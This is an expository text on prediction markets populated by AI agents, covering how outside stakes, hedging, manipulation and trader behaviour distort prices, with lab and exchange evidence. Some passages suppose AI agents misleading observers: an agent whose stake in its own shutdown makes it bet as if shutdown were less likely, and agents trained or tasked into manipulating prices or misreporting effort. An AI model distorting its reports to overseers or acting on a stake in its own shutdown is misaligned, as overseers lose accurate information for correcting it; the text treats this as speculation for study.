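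Someone who runs a market of AI agents can often see much more than the price, including every order and every balance. In the last row of the table, the market maker's price history reveals all three credences, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, even though the closing price reveals only one. For log-utility agents in equilibrium, the observer can turn the betting formula around:

q = p + x·p(1 − p)/w

If an agent with £100 bets full Kelly and holds 147.3 Yes contracts at a price of 0.533, its credence must be 0.9. An observer can infer this only by knowing how the agent bets. If the agent stakes half the Kelly amount, it will hold about 74 contracts at the same price, and an observer who assumes full Kelly betting will put its credence at 0.72 instead of 0.9.

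## Theory of outside stakes: hedging and manipulation

Even an observer who knows an agent's wealth and betting rule can misread its bets if the agent has an outside stake, meaning anything it gains or loses from the event apart from the bet itself. A firm that would lose money in a recession may hedge by paying more for Yes contracts on a recession than it expects them to return, because they pay out when it most needs the money. A trader can also have a stake in the price. If a health agency used the price in a market on the flu season to decide how many vaccine doses to buy, a vaccine maker would gain from a high price. Unlike the hedging firm, which isn't trying to mislead anyone, the vaccine maker gains only if others believe a false price.

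### How a stake changes an agent's odds

Suppose an agent with credence q is thinking of buying a small number of Yes contracts at price p. An extra pound is worth m₁ to the agent if the event happens and m₀ if it doesn't. Each contract gains 1 − p in the first case and loses p in the second, so its expected value to the agent is

q·m₁·(1 − p) − (1 − q)·m₀·p

The agent is willing not to trade when this is zero, which gives

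p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × m₁/m₀

The agent won't trade when the market odds equal its credence odds times the ratio of what money is worth to it in the two cases. Without an outside stake, this ratio is 1, so the no-trade price is the agent's credence.

A log-utility agent values an extra pound in inverse proportion to its wealth. An agent that will have £50 if an event happens and £100 if it doesn't therefore values a pound twice as much if the event happens. If its credence in the event is 0.2, its odds are 1 to 4. The difference in the value of a pound doubles those odds to 1 to 2, so the agent bets as if the probability were 1/3.

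At a price of 0.25, this agent buys about 27 Yes contracts as insurance, although it expects to lose £1.33 on them. It will then have £70 if the event happens and £93 if it doesn't, instead of £50 and £100.

The size of the distortion depends on how large the stake is relative to the agent's wealth. These are the no-trade prices for a log-utility agent with a credence of 0.2 and £100 if the event doesn't happen:

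| Wealth if the event happens | No-trade price |
|---|---|
| £150 | 0.14 |
| £100 (no stake) | 0.20 |
| £90 | 0.22 |
| £50 | 0.33 |
| £10 | 0.71 |

Under constant absolute risk aversion, the no-trade price does not depend on the agent's wealth. A loss of L pounds adds cL to its log-odds, where c is the agent's risk aversion.

A risk-neutral agent has no reason to hedge, because a pound is worth the same to it whether it is rich or poor. With a credence of 0.2, it would expect to lose 5 pence on every Yes contract bought at 0.25, and a possible £50 loss elsewhere doesn't change that. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about a drug company that earns more when flu is widespread. The company may trade to hedge if it is risk-averse, but if it is risk-neutral, those earnings don't affect its best bet.

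### Shared stakes and opposite stakes

When several log-utility agents trade with one another, the price that balances the market satisfies

p/(1 − p) = Σ q·w₀ / Σ (1 − q)·w₁

where w₁ and w₀ are each agent's wealth, before betting, if the event happens and if it doesn't. Suppose every agent has a credence of 0.2 and the same stake as above, with £50 or £100. The price is then 1/3, although nobody thinks the probability is above 0.2. Everyone wants insurance and nobody is better placed than anyone else to sell it, so the price rises until they all stop wanting to buy. If the agents are right about the risk, contracts priced at 0.33 will pay out only 20% of the time.

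Now suppose two agents both have a credence of 0.2 in an event but have opposite stakes in it. The first has £50 if the event happens and £100 if it doesn't, and the second has £100 if it happens and £50 if it doesn't. Their combined wealth is £150 either way, so the price is 0.2. The first agent buys 50 Yes contracts from the second and ends up with £90 whatever happens, while the second ends up with £60. The price matches their beliefs exactly, but an observer would be wrong to take the trading as a sign of disagreement.

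A stake held by one agent moves the price less, but it can badly distort what an observer infers about that agent. Suppose again that A, B and C have log utility, £100 each and credences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, but that C alone will lose £50 elsewhere if the event happens. The price rises from 0.533 to 0.615. C still bets against the event, but holds only 71.5 No contracts instead of 133.9. An observer who knows that C is a Kelly bettor, but not that it has a stake, would infer from this holding that C's credence is 0.45.

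### When winnings are worth less if the event happens

A stake can also push the no-trade price below the agent's credence. Suppose an AI agent has a credence of 0.3 that its operator will shut it down this month, and that winnings would be worth only a quarter as much to it after a shutdown. Its credence odds are 3 to 7, and a quarter of that is 3 to 28, so it bets as if the probability were about 0.10. If every agent in the market were in the same position, the price would also be about 0.10, and an observer would greatly underestimate how likely the agents think a shutdown is.

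These numbers are invented and are not evidence that any AI agent values money this way. An agent that wanted its operator to have the winnings might value them equally with or without a shutdown, and its bets would then match its credence. If winnings were worth nothing to it after a shutdown, it would sell Yes contracts at any price above zero, whatever its credence.

The value of a pound to this agent depends directly on whether the event happens. This differs from hedging in the usual sense because it doesn't require risk aversion. Twice the winnings may be worth exactly twice as much to the agent in each case. Risk neutrality protects a price from outside stakes only if a pound is worth the same whether or not the event happens.

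### Why bets alone cannot reveal a credence

Risk aversion matters little when bets are very small. The statistician Bruno de Finetti relied on this idea, which he called the hypothesis of rigidity. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, show that even very small bets may not reveal an expert's beliefs, because the expert's existing fortune may depend on the event. The log-utility agent above would turn down even a one-penny bet at a price of 1/3. Kadane and Winkler therefore add the condition that the expert's fortune, apart from payments for the forecast, must be independent of the event.

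Their 1988 paper, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999), compares three ways of eliciting a probability from an expert: lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes, which pay a fixed sum if the event happens, much like Yes contracts. All three yield the expert's credence if the expert's utility is linear in money. If it isn't, lotteries still work as long as the expert has no other stake in the event, but scoring rules and promissory notes also require payments close to zero. When an expert has both nonlinear utility and another stake, all three methods can give the wrong answer.

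The 1988 paper reports particularly extreme results for a market in equilibrium, and the example of A, B and C shows how they can arise. Trading at 0.533 with no outside stakes left A with £168.75 if the event happens and £21.43 if it doesn't. An extra pound is therefore worth only 0.127 times as much to A if the event happens as if it doesn't. Multiplying A's credence odds of 9 by 0.127 gives 1.14, which corresponds to a probability of 0.533. The same calculation gives 0.533 for B and C. If the operator now offers each agent a small payment under a proper scoring rule, all three will do best by reporting 0.533, and the operator might conclude that they agree when their credences are far apart. The bets they have already made give them stakes in the event, so an operator who wants to pay for honest probabilities should ask before trading begins.

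For a log-utility agent, an observer who knows its wealth in both cases can correct for the stake. But if the agent cares more about money in one case for some other reason, no set of ordinary bets on the event will reveal its credence. An agent that bets as if the probability were 1/3 could have a credence of 1/3 and value money equally in both cases, a credence of 0.2 and value money twice as much if the event happens, or a credence of 0.5 and value it half as much. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) gives the general result for a two-outcome event. If the agent's credence is q, an observer can substitute any other credence q′, multiply the agent's utility by q/q′ if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − q′) if it doesn't, and predict exactly the same bets at every price.

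Economists have long known about this problem. Leonard Savage, whose theory derives probabilities from choices, wrote to Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Some theorists consider the ambiguity harmless because all the matching pairs predict the agent's choices equally well. That is a good answer for someone who only wants to predict bets, but Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, the later version of the 2021 paper, objects that people often want the belief for another purpose. An investor may ask a property expert about future house prices without caring whether the expert will buy a house. An observer who wants a probability from AI agents is in the same position.

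So the observer needs to know something besides the bets, most simply the ratio m₁/m₀. People usually assume that this ratio equals 1, but Tsakas proposes a way to avoid that assumption. In his example, a woman thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year, and money would be worth more to her if he did. If it were worth twice as much, she would bet as if the chance were 18%. He then enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of receiving a placebo, and she doesn't learn which treatment he gets. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which treatment he had. She can therefore be offered some bets on the treatment that count only if he recovers and others that count only if he doesn't, and these reveal her true probability of the placebo in each case.

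Suppose those bets show that she would put the chance of a placebo at 25% if he recovered and 56.25% if he didn't. Weighted by her probabilities that he does and doesn't recover, these figures must average to the known 50%, so she must give him a 20% chance of recovery overall. By Bayes' rule, she gives him a 0.25 × 0.20 / 0.50 = 10% chance of recovery on the placebo, which is the credence the observer wanted.

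As an alternative to a drug trial, Tsakas suggests telling the woman that a doctor predicts recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose diagnoses are pure noise. An operator could in principle similarly give an AI agent a prediction of its own shutdown that has a 50% chance of being noise. This would work only if winnings kept some value after a shutdown and the agent believed the stated 50%. The basic method also assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. If it doesn't, the operator needs extra data on how it updates.

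### Traders who profit from a false price

Risk-neutral traders can still distort a market's price if they have an outside stake in it, because a bet that moves the price earns them money elsewhere. Chen and colleagues mention a similar real attempt, in which a party emailed its members before the 1999 Berlin state election and encouraged them to buy its contracts in an election market, hoping to influence voters. The price moved temporarily.

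Their model has two risk-neutral traders, Alice and Bob, and an LMSR market maker. Each trader privately receives either favourable or unfavourable information. Alice trades once, then Bob sees the new price and trades once, and the market closes. Like the vaccine maker, Alice also receives an outside payment that rises with the closing price, and Bob knows this.

In one of their examples, Alice's credence is 0.64 if her information is favourable and 0.54 if it isn't. Whatever Bob knows, convincing him that Alice's information is favourable raises the closing price by 10 percentage points. Suppose b is 100 and Alice is paid £1 outside the market for each percentage point of the closing price. If her information is unfavourable, moving the price to 0.64 instead of 0.54 costs her £2.10 in expected market profit but earns her £10 outside. If Bob took a price of 0.64 to mean that her information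 was favourable, Alice would always move the price there, so honest trading can't last.

Alice can still reveal favourable information by moving the price past her credence. If her information is unfavourable, moving the price to 0.747 would cost her £10, as much as she could gain by deceiving Bob. If it is favourable, the same move costs her only about £2.80, because the price is closer to her credence. Moving to 0.747 therefore proves that her information is favourable, and Bob then sets the closing price that honest trading would have produced. The economist Michael Spence used the same reasoning to explain how able workers might distinguish themselves through education that makes them no more productive. In this equilibrium the closing price reflects everything the traders know, but anyone who reads Alice's trade as her credence will be wrong by 11 points.

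Chen and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists exactly when Alice would be willing to push the price at least as high with favourable information as with unfavourable information. This condition always holds if her information and Bob's are independent, but it can fail if unfavourable information for Alice makes it likely that Bob has favourable information. In a version of their second example, fooling Bob is worth about £96 to Alice when her information is unfavourable, while convincing him of the truth is worth only about £4 when it is favourable. She would push the price up to 0.66 to deceive him but only up to 0.12 to inform him, so Bob cannot take any price she is willing to set as proof that she is honest.

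Even when an informative equilibrium exists, the traders may end up in another one. In the first example, Alice could move the price to 0.64 whatever she knows, so Bob would learn nothing. The closing price would then depend only on Bob's information and would be either 0.99 or 0.09. Chen and colleagues think the informative equilibria are more plausible, partly because Bob shouldn't suspect Alice of bluffing with a move that would lose her money if her information were unfavourable. That requires a good deal of reasoning from both traders.

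Bob also has to know about Alice's stake. Suppose instead that he knows only the probability that she has one. Alice moves the price to 0.64 if she has favourable information and no stake, but she can make the same move if she has unfavourable information and a stake. Chen and colleagues prove that if the outside payment is large enough, no equilibrium lets Bob always tell these two cases apart, however unlikely the payment is. A stake that everyone knows about may therefore do less damage to the closing price than one that other traders only suspect.

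### Hiding information for use in another market

Alice's outside payment could also come from a second market. In their slides *Composition of Markets with Conflicting Incentives*, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Moller (2010) explain a model by Dimitrov and Sami. Alice trades in one market while Bob watches, then Bob trades in a related market, and Alice trades there after him. If Alice trades honestly in the first market, she may reveal what she knows, and Bob can then make the profit she would have made in the second.

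The slides illustrate this with four equally likely outcomes. Alice's information rules out two of them, and Bob's rules out a different pair, so together they know the answer. If Alice has revealed nothing, Bob raises the price of the true outcome from 0.25 to 0.50, and Alice then raises it to 1. With b at 100, she earns £69. If she has already revealed her information, Bob raises the price straight to 1 and she earns nothing.

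Suppose the first market is only about Alice's own information, opens at 0.50 and has a b of 50. Trading honestly there would earn her about £35, so she would rather stay out and keep the £69. The first market's price then stays at 0.50 even though Alice knows the answer, while the second market still closes at the right price because she no longer has a reason to hide what she knows.

In the general model, Alice may randomize her first trade so that Bob can infer what she knows only imprecisely. The more the second market pays relative to the first, the more she wants to conceal. Dimitrov and Sami define a limiting ratio, the highest ratio of second-market to first-market payoffs at which honesty in the first market is still her best policy. For some combinations of questions this ratio is infinite, so honesty is best however much more the second market pays. A sponsor running many markets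 with the same AI agents could therefore lose information in a small market because of a larger one on a related question, even if each market would reward honest trading on its own.

### Manipulators who don't mind losing money

In the model by Chen and colleagues, Alice's market losses limit her manipulation. Huang and Shoham, in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2014), consider a manipulator that wants only to raise the price and doesn't care about its own losses. In equilibrium it pretends to have one of the most favourable pieces of information, choosing among them at random. They propose limiting how far a single trade can move the price. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, point out that such limits may also prevent honest traders from revealing all they know.

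Other traders can correct a manipulated price if they recognize that it is wrong. In the model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), later trades partly undo a manipulation, quickly at first and then more slowly as the price approaches its old level. Some of the effect can last because traders learn from the price. Markets should be harder to manipulate when they have more traders and when those traders have less to learn from the price. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies a similar danger by simulating a market with one large, biased trader and others who partly follow the price.

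Learning from prices would have this drawback in the two-sensor example, where the second agent moved the price from 0.80 to 0.94. If its partner had been a manipulator with no report, the right price would have been 0.80, and an agent that ignored the price would have avoided the mistake.

### What an AI agent might have at stake

The mathematics above applies to any agent that maximizes expected utility. The models show what would follow if an agent had a given stake and acted on it, but none of them measures what an AI agent has at stake. Whether real AI agents have such stakes and act on them is conjecture.

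The operator's holdings are the easiest stake to imagine and check. If a company tells its agent to protect the value of all the company's investments, the agent should hedge the company's risks as a human employee would. Someone who can see those investments can estimate the ratio m₁/m₀ and correct for it. It is less clear whether an agent that knows about the investments, but hasn't been told to protect them, would let them affect its bets. An operator that profits from a high price could also tell its agent to push the price up, and other traders might be unable to tell.

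Training could create stakes that are harder to see. If developers reward a model when users like its forecasts, it might learn to favour prices that users want to see, whatever it believes. Rewarding only the richest agent in each market could teach agents to take large gambles. Unlike a share portfolio, though, past rewards affect a model only by shaping its behaviour, and the trained model may or may not act as if further reward depended on its next trade. If a model's balance doesn't affect its choices, even a weak preference about the price could make it the kind of manipulator that Huang and Shoham describe.

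An agent's task may give it a stake in the event, for example if it trades on whether it will finish a piece of software on time. It can then affect the outcome as well as the price. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models traders who bet and then take actions that determine the result. Di and colleagues study two employees who bet on their own project. If the burden of effort falls within a certain range, both report truthfully and work as hard as they would have without the market. If they are indifferent to effort, they may slack off and misreport. An AI agent that is also indifferent to effort might be closest to this last case, although this too is speculation. The stake could also come from how people use the price, for example if an overseer uses it to decide whether to shut the agent down.

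Opposite stakes can cancel, as they did for the two agents with £50 and £100. Agents working for different operators might well have opposite stakes, but any stake that came from training would probably be common to all copies of a model. Those copies would all distort the price in the same direction, and adding more of them would not bring it closer to their credence.

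## Laboratory markets with human traders

In a real market, an observer sees the price but has to guess the traders' beliefs and attitudes to risk, which is why Wolfers and Zitzewitz had to use opinions from a football contest. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what each trader knows, can pay traders to state their credences, and can measure their risk attitudes separately. The experimenter can then directly measure the gap between the price and the mean credence.

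### Markets with known beliefs

Mantovani and Filippin, in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?* (2026), ran such markets with 440 people. In each round, a computer randomly picked one of four urns, which held 47, 49, 51 or 53 blue marbles out of 100. A contract paid €1 if most of the marbles in that urn were blue. Each market had 11 traders with €10 each, and each trader privately received a different number within five of the true count. For example, if the urn held 47 blue marbles, the traders received 42 to 52.

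In that case, the four traders with numbers up to 45 could work out that the contract was worthless. The two with 46 or 47 should have had a credence of 1/3, and the five with 48 to 52 had learned nothing and should have stayed at 1/2. These credences average (4 × 0 + 2 × 1/3 + 5 × 1/2)/11, or 0.288. Belief averaging would give that average as the price, while information aggregation would give a price of 0, because all 11 numbers together identify the urn.

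Traders stated their probabilities before and after trading, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a fixed €2 prize. Because the prize was fixed, risk-averse traders had no reason to misstate their probabilities. Mantovani and Filippin also never paid anyone for both a bet and a stated belief from the same round, so traders couldn't use one to hedge the other.

To measure risk attitudes, the experimenters asked each participant how much of €2 to put into a gamble with equal chances of returning 2.5 times the stake or nothing. They then put the more cautious half of each session's participants in one market and the bolder half in another, without telling anyone the basis for the split.

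Half the sessions used a call auction, in which traders submitted orders without seeing anyone else's and a single price then cleared the market. The other half used a double auction, an open order book where traders could watch one another's offers and trades for three minutes.

The result that a price equals the traders' original mean credence usually assumes that they don't learn from the price. Economists call the outcome under this assumption a prior information equilibrium. Mantovani and Filippin expected the assumption to hold in the call auction, where a trader would have to imagine what each possible price might reveal. They expected it to fail in the double auction, where learning should push the price past the mean credence and towards the truth.

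### How far prices were from the mean credence

The results were almost the reverse. Filippin and Mantovani (2023), in *Risk aversion and information aggregation in binary-asset markets*, report these average prices for the call auctions:

| Blue marbles | Mean credence | Predicted price with risk-neutral traders | Average call-auction price | Price if traders pooled their information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
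| 47 | 0.288 | 0.455 | 0.406 | 0 |
| 49 | 0.409 | 0.500 | 0.432 | 0 |
| 51 | 0.591 | 0.500 | 0.506 | 1 |
| 53 | 0.712 | 0.545 | 0.560 | 1 |

The average call-auction price was 2 to 15 points from the mean credence, always towards 0.5. Double-auction prices started out similar but moved towards the mean credence during trading, and closing prices did not differ significantly from it for any urn. Closing prices were still far from the contract's actual value. They were nearer to the mean credence in 90% of rounds, and on the wrong side of 0.5 in 22%.

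In an experiment by Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019), some traders knew more than others about an asset's value. Double-auction prices were clearly more accurate than both call-auction prices and the mean and median of individual forecasts.

### Why risk attitudes barely showed in prices

Traders in the bold markets had an average risk aversion of 0.23, and those in the cautious markets averaged 1.41, on a scale where 0 is risk neutrality and 1 is log utility. According to the theory, prices in the cautious markets should have been about 15 points further from 0.5 for the urns with 47 and 53 blue marbles, and about 9 points further for the other two. Mantovani and Filippin found differences of less than 4 points, some in the wrong direction, and no statistically significant effect overall.

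The traders committed only about half of their money, whereas risk-neutral traders would have bet everything. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that they were close to risk-neutral because they regarded €10 as trivial. Call-auction prices, however, were close to the risk-neutral prediction. Filippin and Mantovani also found that, as expected, the least risk-averse quarter of traders wanted to trade 27% more contracts on average than the most risk-averse quarter.

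When placing orders, traders also acted as if they knew less than they did. In theory, a trader switches from buying to selling when the price passes their credence, however risk-averse they are. Traders who should have had a credence of 2/3 switched at about 0.55. They had just stated an average probability of 0.76, so they hadn't misunderstood their information. Filippin and Mantovani call this "operational conservatism". They estimate that the average trader bet as if their credence were 64% of the way from its true value to 0.5, so a trader certain that the contract was worthless would bet as if the probability were 0.32.

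This could also explain why cautious and bold markets had similar prices. Risk aversion pushes the price away from 0.5, operational conservatism pulls it back toward 0.5, and the more cautious traders seemed to show more of both. However, Filippin and Mantovani proposed this explanation after seeing the data, and the difference in conservatism between the two groups was not quite statistically significant.

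Noise may matter just as much. The experimenters sorted people by a single choice, which correlated only weakly (0.16) with the risk aversion they later estimated from the same people's orders. The median estimate was 1.95 in the cautious markets and 1.72 in the bold ones. With these values, the standard formula gives a price difference of only about two points, even for the most informative urns. The call-auction experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about nine points, so it could easily have missed a two-point difference.

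The missing effect is therefore weak evidence against the theory of how risk attitudes affect prices. The gap between call-auction prices and mean credences is a more serious problem for the theory. If risk aversion was near 1.8, prices should have been further from 0.5 than the mean credence was, but they were much closer to 0.5. The theory fails here because it assumes that people bet on what they believe. Practice may reduce conservatism, which was estimated at 73% in the first round and 54% in the last three.

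### What traders learn from the price

Filippin and Mantovani tested whether traders in the call auction were learning from possible prices by running extra sessions in which a computer drew the price at random. A random price carries no information about what other traders know, yet people submitted much the same orders. The no-learning assumption therefore seems to hold in the call auction, but the price there still differed from the mean credence.

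After seeing actual prices, traders changed their beliefs, and the average trader became less accurate in both kinds of market. Those whose number proved the contract worthless gave it a 4% chance of paying before trading, but 13% after the double auction and 16% after the call auction. Those who could be sure it would pay went from about 97% to 90% in the double auction and 84% in the call auction. Mantovani and Filippin conclude that traders moved their beliefs towards the price instead of working out what it implied about the urn.

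Oddly, double-auction prices improved while beliefs got worse. Mantovani and Filippin suggest that a trader with a credence of 0.04 might at first bid as if it were 0.25. By the end, the trader's credence might have risen to 0.13, but if the trader now bids closer to that credence, the bids will still be more accurate than before. Their experiment can't show why this would happen. They also note that prices and beliefs need not meet exactly at the original mean, so the close match in the double auction may be partly luck.

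How learning affects the theory depends on how traders learn. If log-utility traders all move their credences halfway towards the equilibrium price, they bet as half-Kelly bettors would. The price doesn't change, but an observer could mistake them for more cautious traders who had learned nothing. If they instead deduce one another's evidence, the price moves to the pooled probability, and an observer can no longer infer their original beliefs from it.

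Human traders seem to make such deductions only partly. In *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, Page and Siemroth (2021) estimated how much of traders' information reached prices, using data from earlier experiments in which the researchers knew exactly what information each trader had. Galanis gives their sample as 664 markets from five studies. Prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information.

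Belief averaging alone would produce a similar pattern. If all 11 traders in an urn market saw the number 43, their average credence would be 0, but if only one saw it, the other ten traders' credences would keep the average above 0. Some laboratory markets do even worse. In *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, Shachat and Srinivasan (2022) report prices that were fairly stable but uncorrelated with the asset's true value.

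### Random shocks to 817 real markets

If traders move their beliefs towards the price, a meaningless trade could have a lasting effect. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* tested this on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money they could convert into donations to charity. The researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought enough Yes contracts to raise the price by 5 points in the first group and enough No contracts to lower it by 5 points in the second, and they left the third group alone.

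| Time since the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets |
|---|---|
| Immediately after | about 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the gap remained after two months, although the bets contained no information. Because the groups were random, other news is unlikely to explain the gap.

Shocks may last partly because traders learn from the price. About 9% of the questions also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site where traders could find another forecast. In those markets 47% of the gap disappeared within a week, compared with 23% in the others, though this difference was only marginally significant. Shocks can also last without any learning. In the study's simulation of 11 log-utility traders with fixed beliefs, a shock from 0.50 to 0.55 faded by only about 40%, because cautious traders with limited money won't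 bet enough to undo it. Inactivity probably mattered too. After a week, the gap was 4.9 points in markets with more recent trading and 8.1 points in quieter ones.

These markets were small, averaging 27 traders at the time of the bet, and the researchers excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. A follow-up on 110 markets with a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results. In contrast, when the economist Colin Camerer placed and then cancelled bets on racehorses, the effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Traders on a large exchange might correct a 5-point error just as fast.

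### When traders dislike unknown odds

Mantovani and Filippin mention perceived ambiguity as one possible reason why people's bets reflect only part of what they know. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds, which is different from a dislike of risk. In a common model, a trader has a range of credences rather than a single one and judges each bet by the credence in that range that makes it look worst.

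Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2024), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, show how this can stop a market from working. In their example, a contract pays 1 if Britain votes to leave the EU. The other possible outcomes are a vote to remain and a cancelled vote. One trader knows only whether the vote has been cancelled, and another knows only whether Britain has voted to remain. If Britain has voted to leave, the two together have enough information to know it.

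Suppose the market uses the Brier rule and opens at 0. If the first trader had a single credence above 0, she would raise the price. The second trader would then realize that the vote hadn't been cancelled and move the price to 1. But suppose the first trader's credence could be anything from 0 to 0.4. Raising the price to 0.1 would earn her 0.07 on average if the right credence is 0.4, but lose her 0.01 if it is 0. Because she decides by the worst case, she leaves the price at 0. She would have done the same if the vote had been cancelled, so the second trader learns nothing. If he also can't rule out a credence of 0, he leaves the price at 0 too.

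The outcome would differ if the market opened at 0.30. The first trader would again leave the price alone, because 0.30 is within her range. But she would have moved it to 0 if the vote had been cancelled, so by doing nothing she reveals that it went ahead, and the second trader moves the price to 1. Whoever chooses the opening price can therefore determine whether the market finds the answer, even without knowing anything about the event. In both cases, the first trader's inaction shows only that the price is somewhere in her range and doesn't reveal a credence.

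Galanis and colleagues found both effects in laboratory markets. For contracts like this one, prices aggregated information significantly worse when traders had imprecise beliefs than when they had precise ones, and the size of the gap depended on the opening price. They also identified a class of contracts that avoids both problems in theory, and these contracts performed about equally well in the laboratory with precise and imprecise beliefs. However, whether a contract belongs to this class depends on which trader knows what, and they prove that no contract belongs to it for every possible division of information among traders.

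## Prices on real exchanges and the favorite-longshot bias

Real exchanges attract far more traders and money than laboratory markets, but they don't record what traders believe, so researchers can compare prices only with outcomes. The best-known error they find is the favorite-longshot bias, in which contracts on unlikely outcomes (longshots) cost too much and contracts on likely outcomes (favorites) cost too little.

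Researchers measure the bias by grouping contracts by price and calculating what share of each group paid out. Suppose that contracts priced at 5 cents pay a dollar 3% of the time. The price is then 2 percentage points too high, and buyers lose 40% of their money on average. Buyers of the matching No contracts gain only about 2% on average from the same error, because their contracts cost 95 cents and pay a dollar 97% of the time.

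The average return also depends on how it is calculated. In this example, one side's losses equal the other side's gains, so the return on all the money staked is zero, but the simple average of the two sides' returns is −19%.

Richard Griffith first described the bias in 1949, in bets on American horse races. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) found it again in 6.4 million US horse starts from 1992 to 2001. Bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, while betting on the favorite in every race lost 5.5%. Even favorites lost money because the racetrack keeps a share of every pool.

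### Kalshi

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 Yes contracts that traded on Kalshi between 2021 and April 2025. They collected each contract's closing price and, where possible, its price at 24-hour intervals over the previous ten days. Each Yes price implies a No price, which gave them 313,972 prices in all.

Contracts with higher prices won more often, and prices became more accurate as closing approached. But contracts costing 10 cents or less had an average return below −60% after fees. Returns improved as prices rose, and contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit.

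The errors look much smaller as probabilities. A straight line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to the Yes prices implies that 5-cent contracts paid out about 3.4% of the time and 95-cent contracts about 96.5% of the time. Someone who used these prices as forecasts would be off by less than 2 percentage points, although buying the 5-cent contracts would be a very bad investment.

Kalshi's records also show who posted each offer (the maker) and who accepted it (the taker). Takers had an average return of −31.5%, compared with −9.6% for makers. Takers accept worse prices to trade immediately, and only they paid fees during this period. They also bought more than half of the cheapest contracts. Makers lost money on cheap contracts too, but they earned an average of 2.6% on contracts that cost 50 cents or more.

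Bürgi and colleagues suggest several reasons why traders had not bought favorites until the bias disappeared, even though such purchases earned 2.6% on average within days. The return had a standard deviation of 33%, so the profit was far from safe. The markets were also small, with average total trading of about $526,000 even among the busiest tenth of contracts. And traders may not have known about the pattern, which showed some sign of weakening in 2025.

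### Polymarket and the choice of average

In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts. They counted purchases below 10 cents as longshots and purchases at 90 cents or more as favorites, and calculated what each purchase would have returned before fees if the buyer had held it until the market resolved.

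| How the returns are averaged | Longshot return | 95% interval | Favorite return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.28% |
| All purchases pooled, so every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.83% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.39% |

An event here is a group of related contracts. The 2024 presidential election, for example, was one event with a separate contract for each candidate. All three calculations use the same purchases, but longshots lost money in the first two and made money in the third.

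Suppose, for example, that one event has ten contracts, and longshot bets on each of them return −20%. Four other events have one contract each, and longshot bets on those return +10%. The average across the 14 contracts is −11%, because the big event counts ten times. The average across the five events is +4%. If 80% of the money goes into the big event, the pooled return is −14%.

Polymarket's data have the same structure. Weighting each event equally, instead of each contract, raised the longshot return by 10.3 points, because events with many contracts tended to have worse returns. Weighting events by the money spent on longshots then lowered it by 23.4 points, because the most popular events also had worse returns. The pooled figure describes what happened to bettors' money, but its interval includes zero, so by itself it is weak evidence of a loss.

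These returns don't directly measure how far prices were from the true frequencies. When every contract counted equally, longshots paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, even though their average return was negative. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and wins 0.5% of the time, and another costs 8 cents and wins 9.5% of the time. The first returns −50% and the second +19%, for an average of −16%. But the first price is only 0.5 points too high and the second is 1.5 points too low, so on average the prices are too low.

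The largest errors in probability were in the middle of the price range. When each contract is weighted equally, those bought at 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those bought at 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.3 percentage points more often. For someone reading prices as probabilities, these errors matter more than the well-known losses on longshots.

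### Sports, politics and weather

The bias also depends on the subject. These are the longshot returns that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found in four of Polymarket's categories:

| Category | Contracts count equally | Purchases pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% |

Politics and crypto show the bias under both methods, and favorites in those categories made money. In sports, which accounts for more than half of the contracts, longshots did not lose on either measure, though both estimates are too uncertain to show that they gained. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites earlier evidence of a reverse bias in baseball and hockey betting elsewhere.

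Timing may be part of the reason. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket by fitting the equation

ln(f/(1 − f)) = a + b·ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is the price and f is how often contracts at that price pay out. If a is near zero, a slope b above 1 means that prices are too close to 0.5, as in the favorite-longshot bias, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. For Kalshi sports contracts, the slope was between 0.90 and 1.10 in the last two days before resolution but 1.74 more than a month ahead. If most sports bets are placed shortly before the game, this could hide a bias at longer horizons, but that is a guess.

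Political prices were too close to 0.5 at almost every horizon, while weather prices were too far from 0.5 during the last two days. Le estimates that events priced at 0.75 happen 89% of the time in politics but only 69% of the time in weather.

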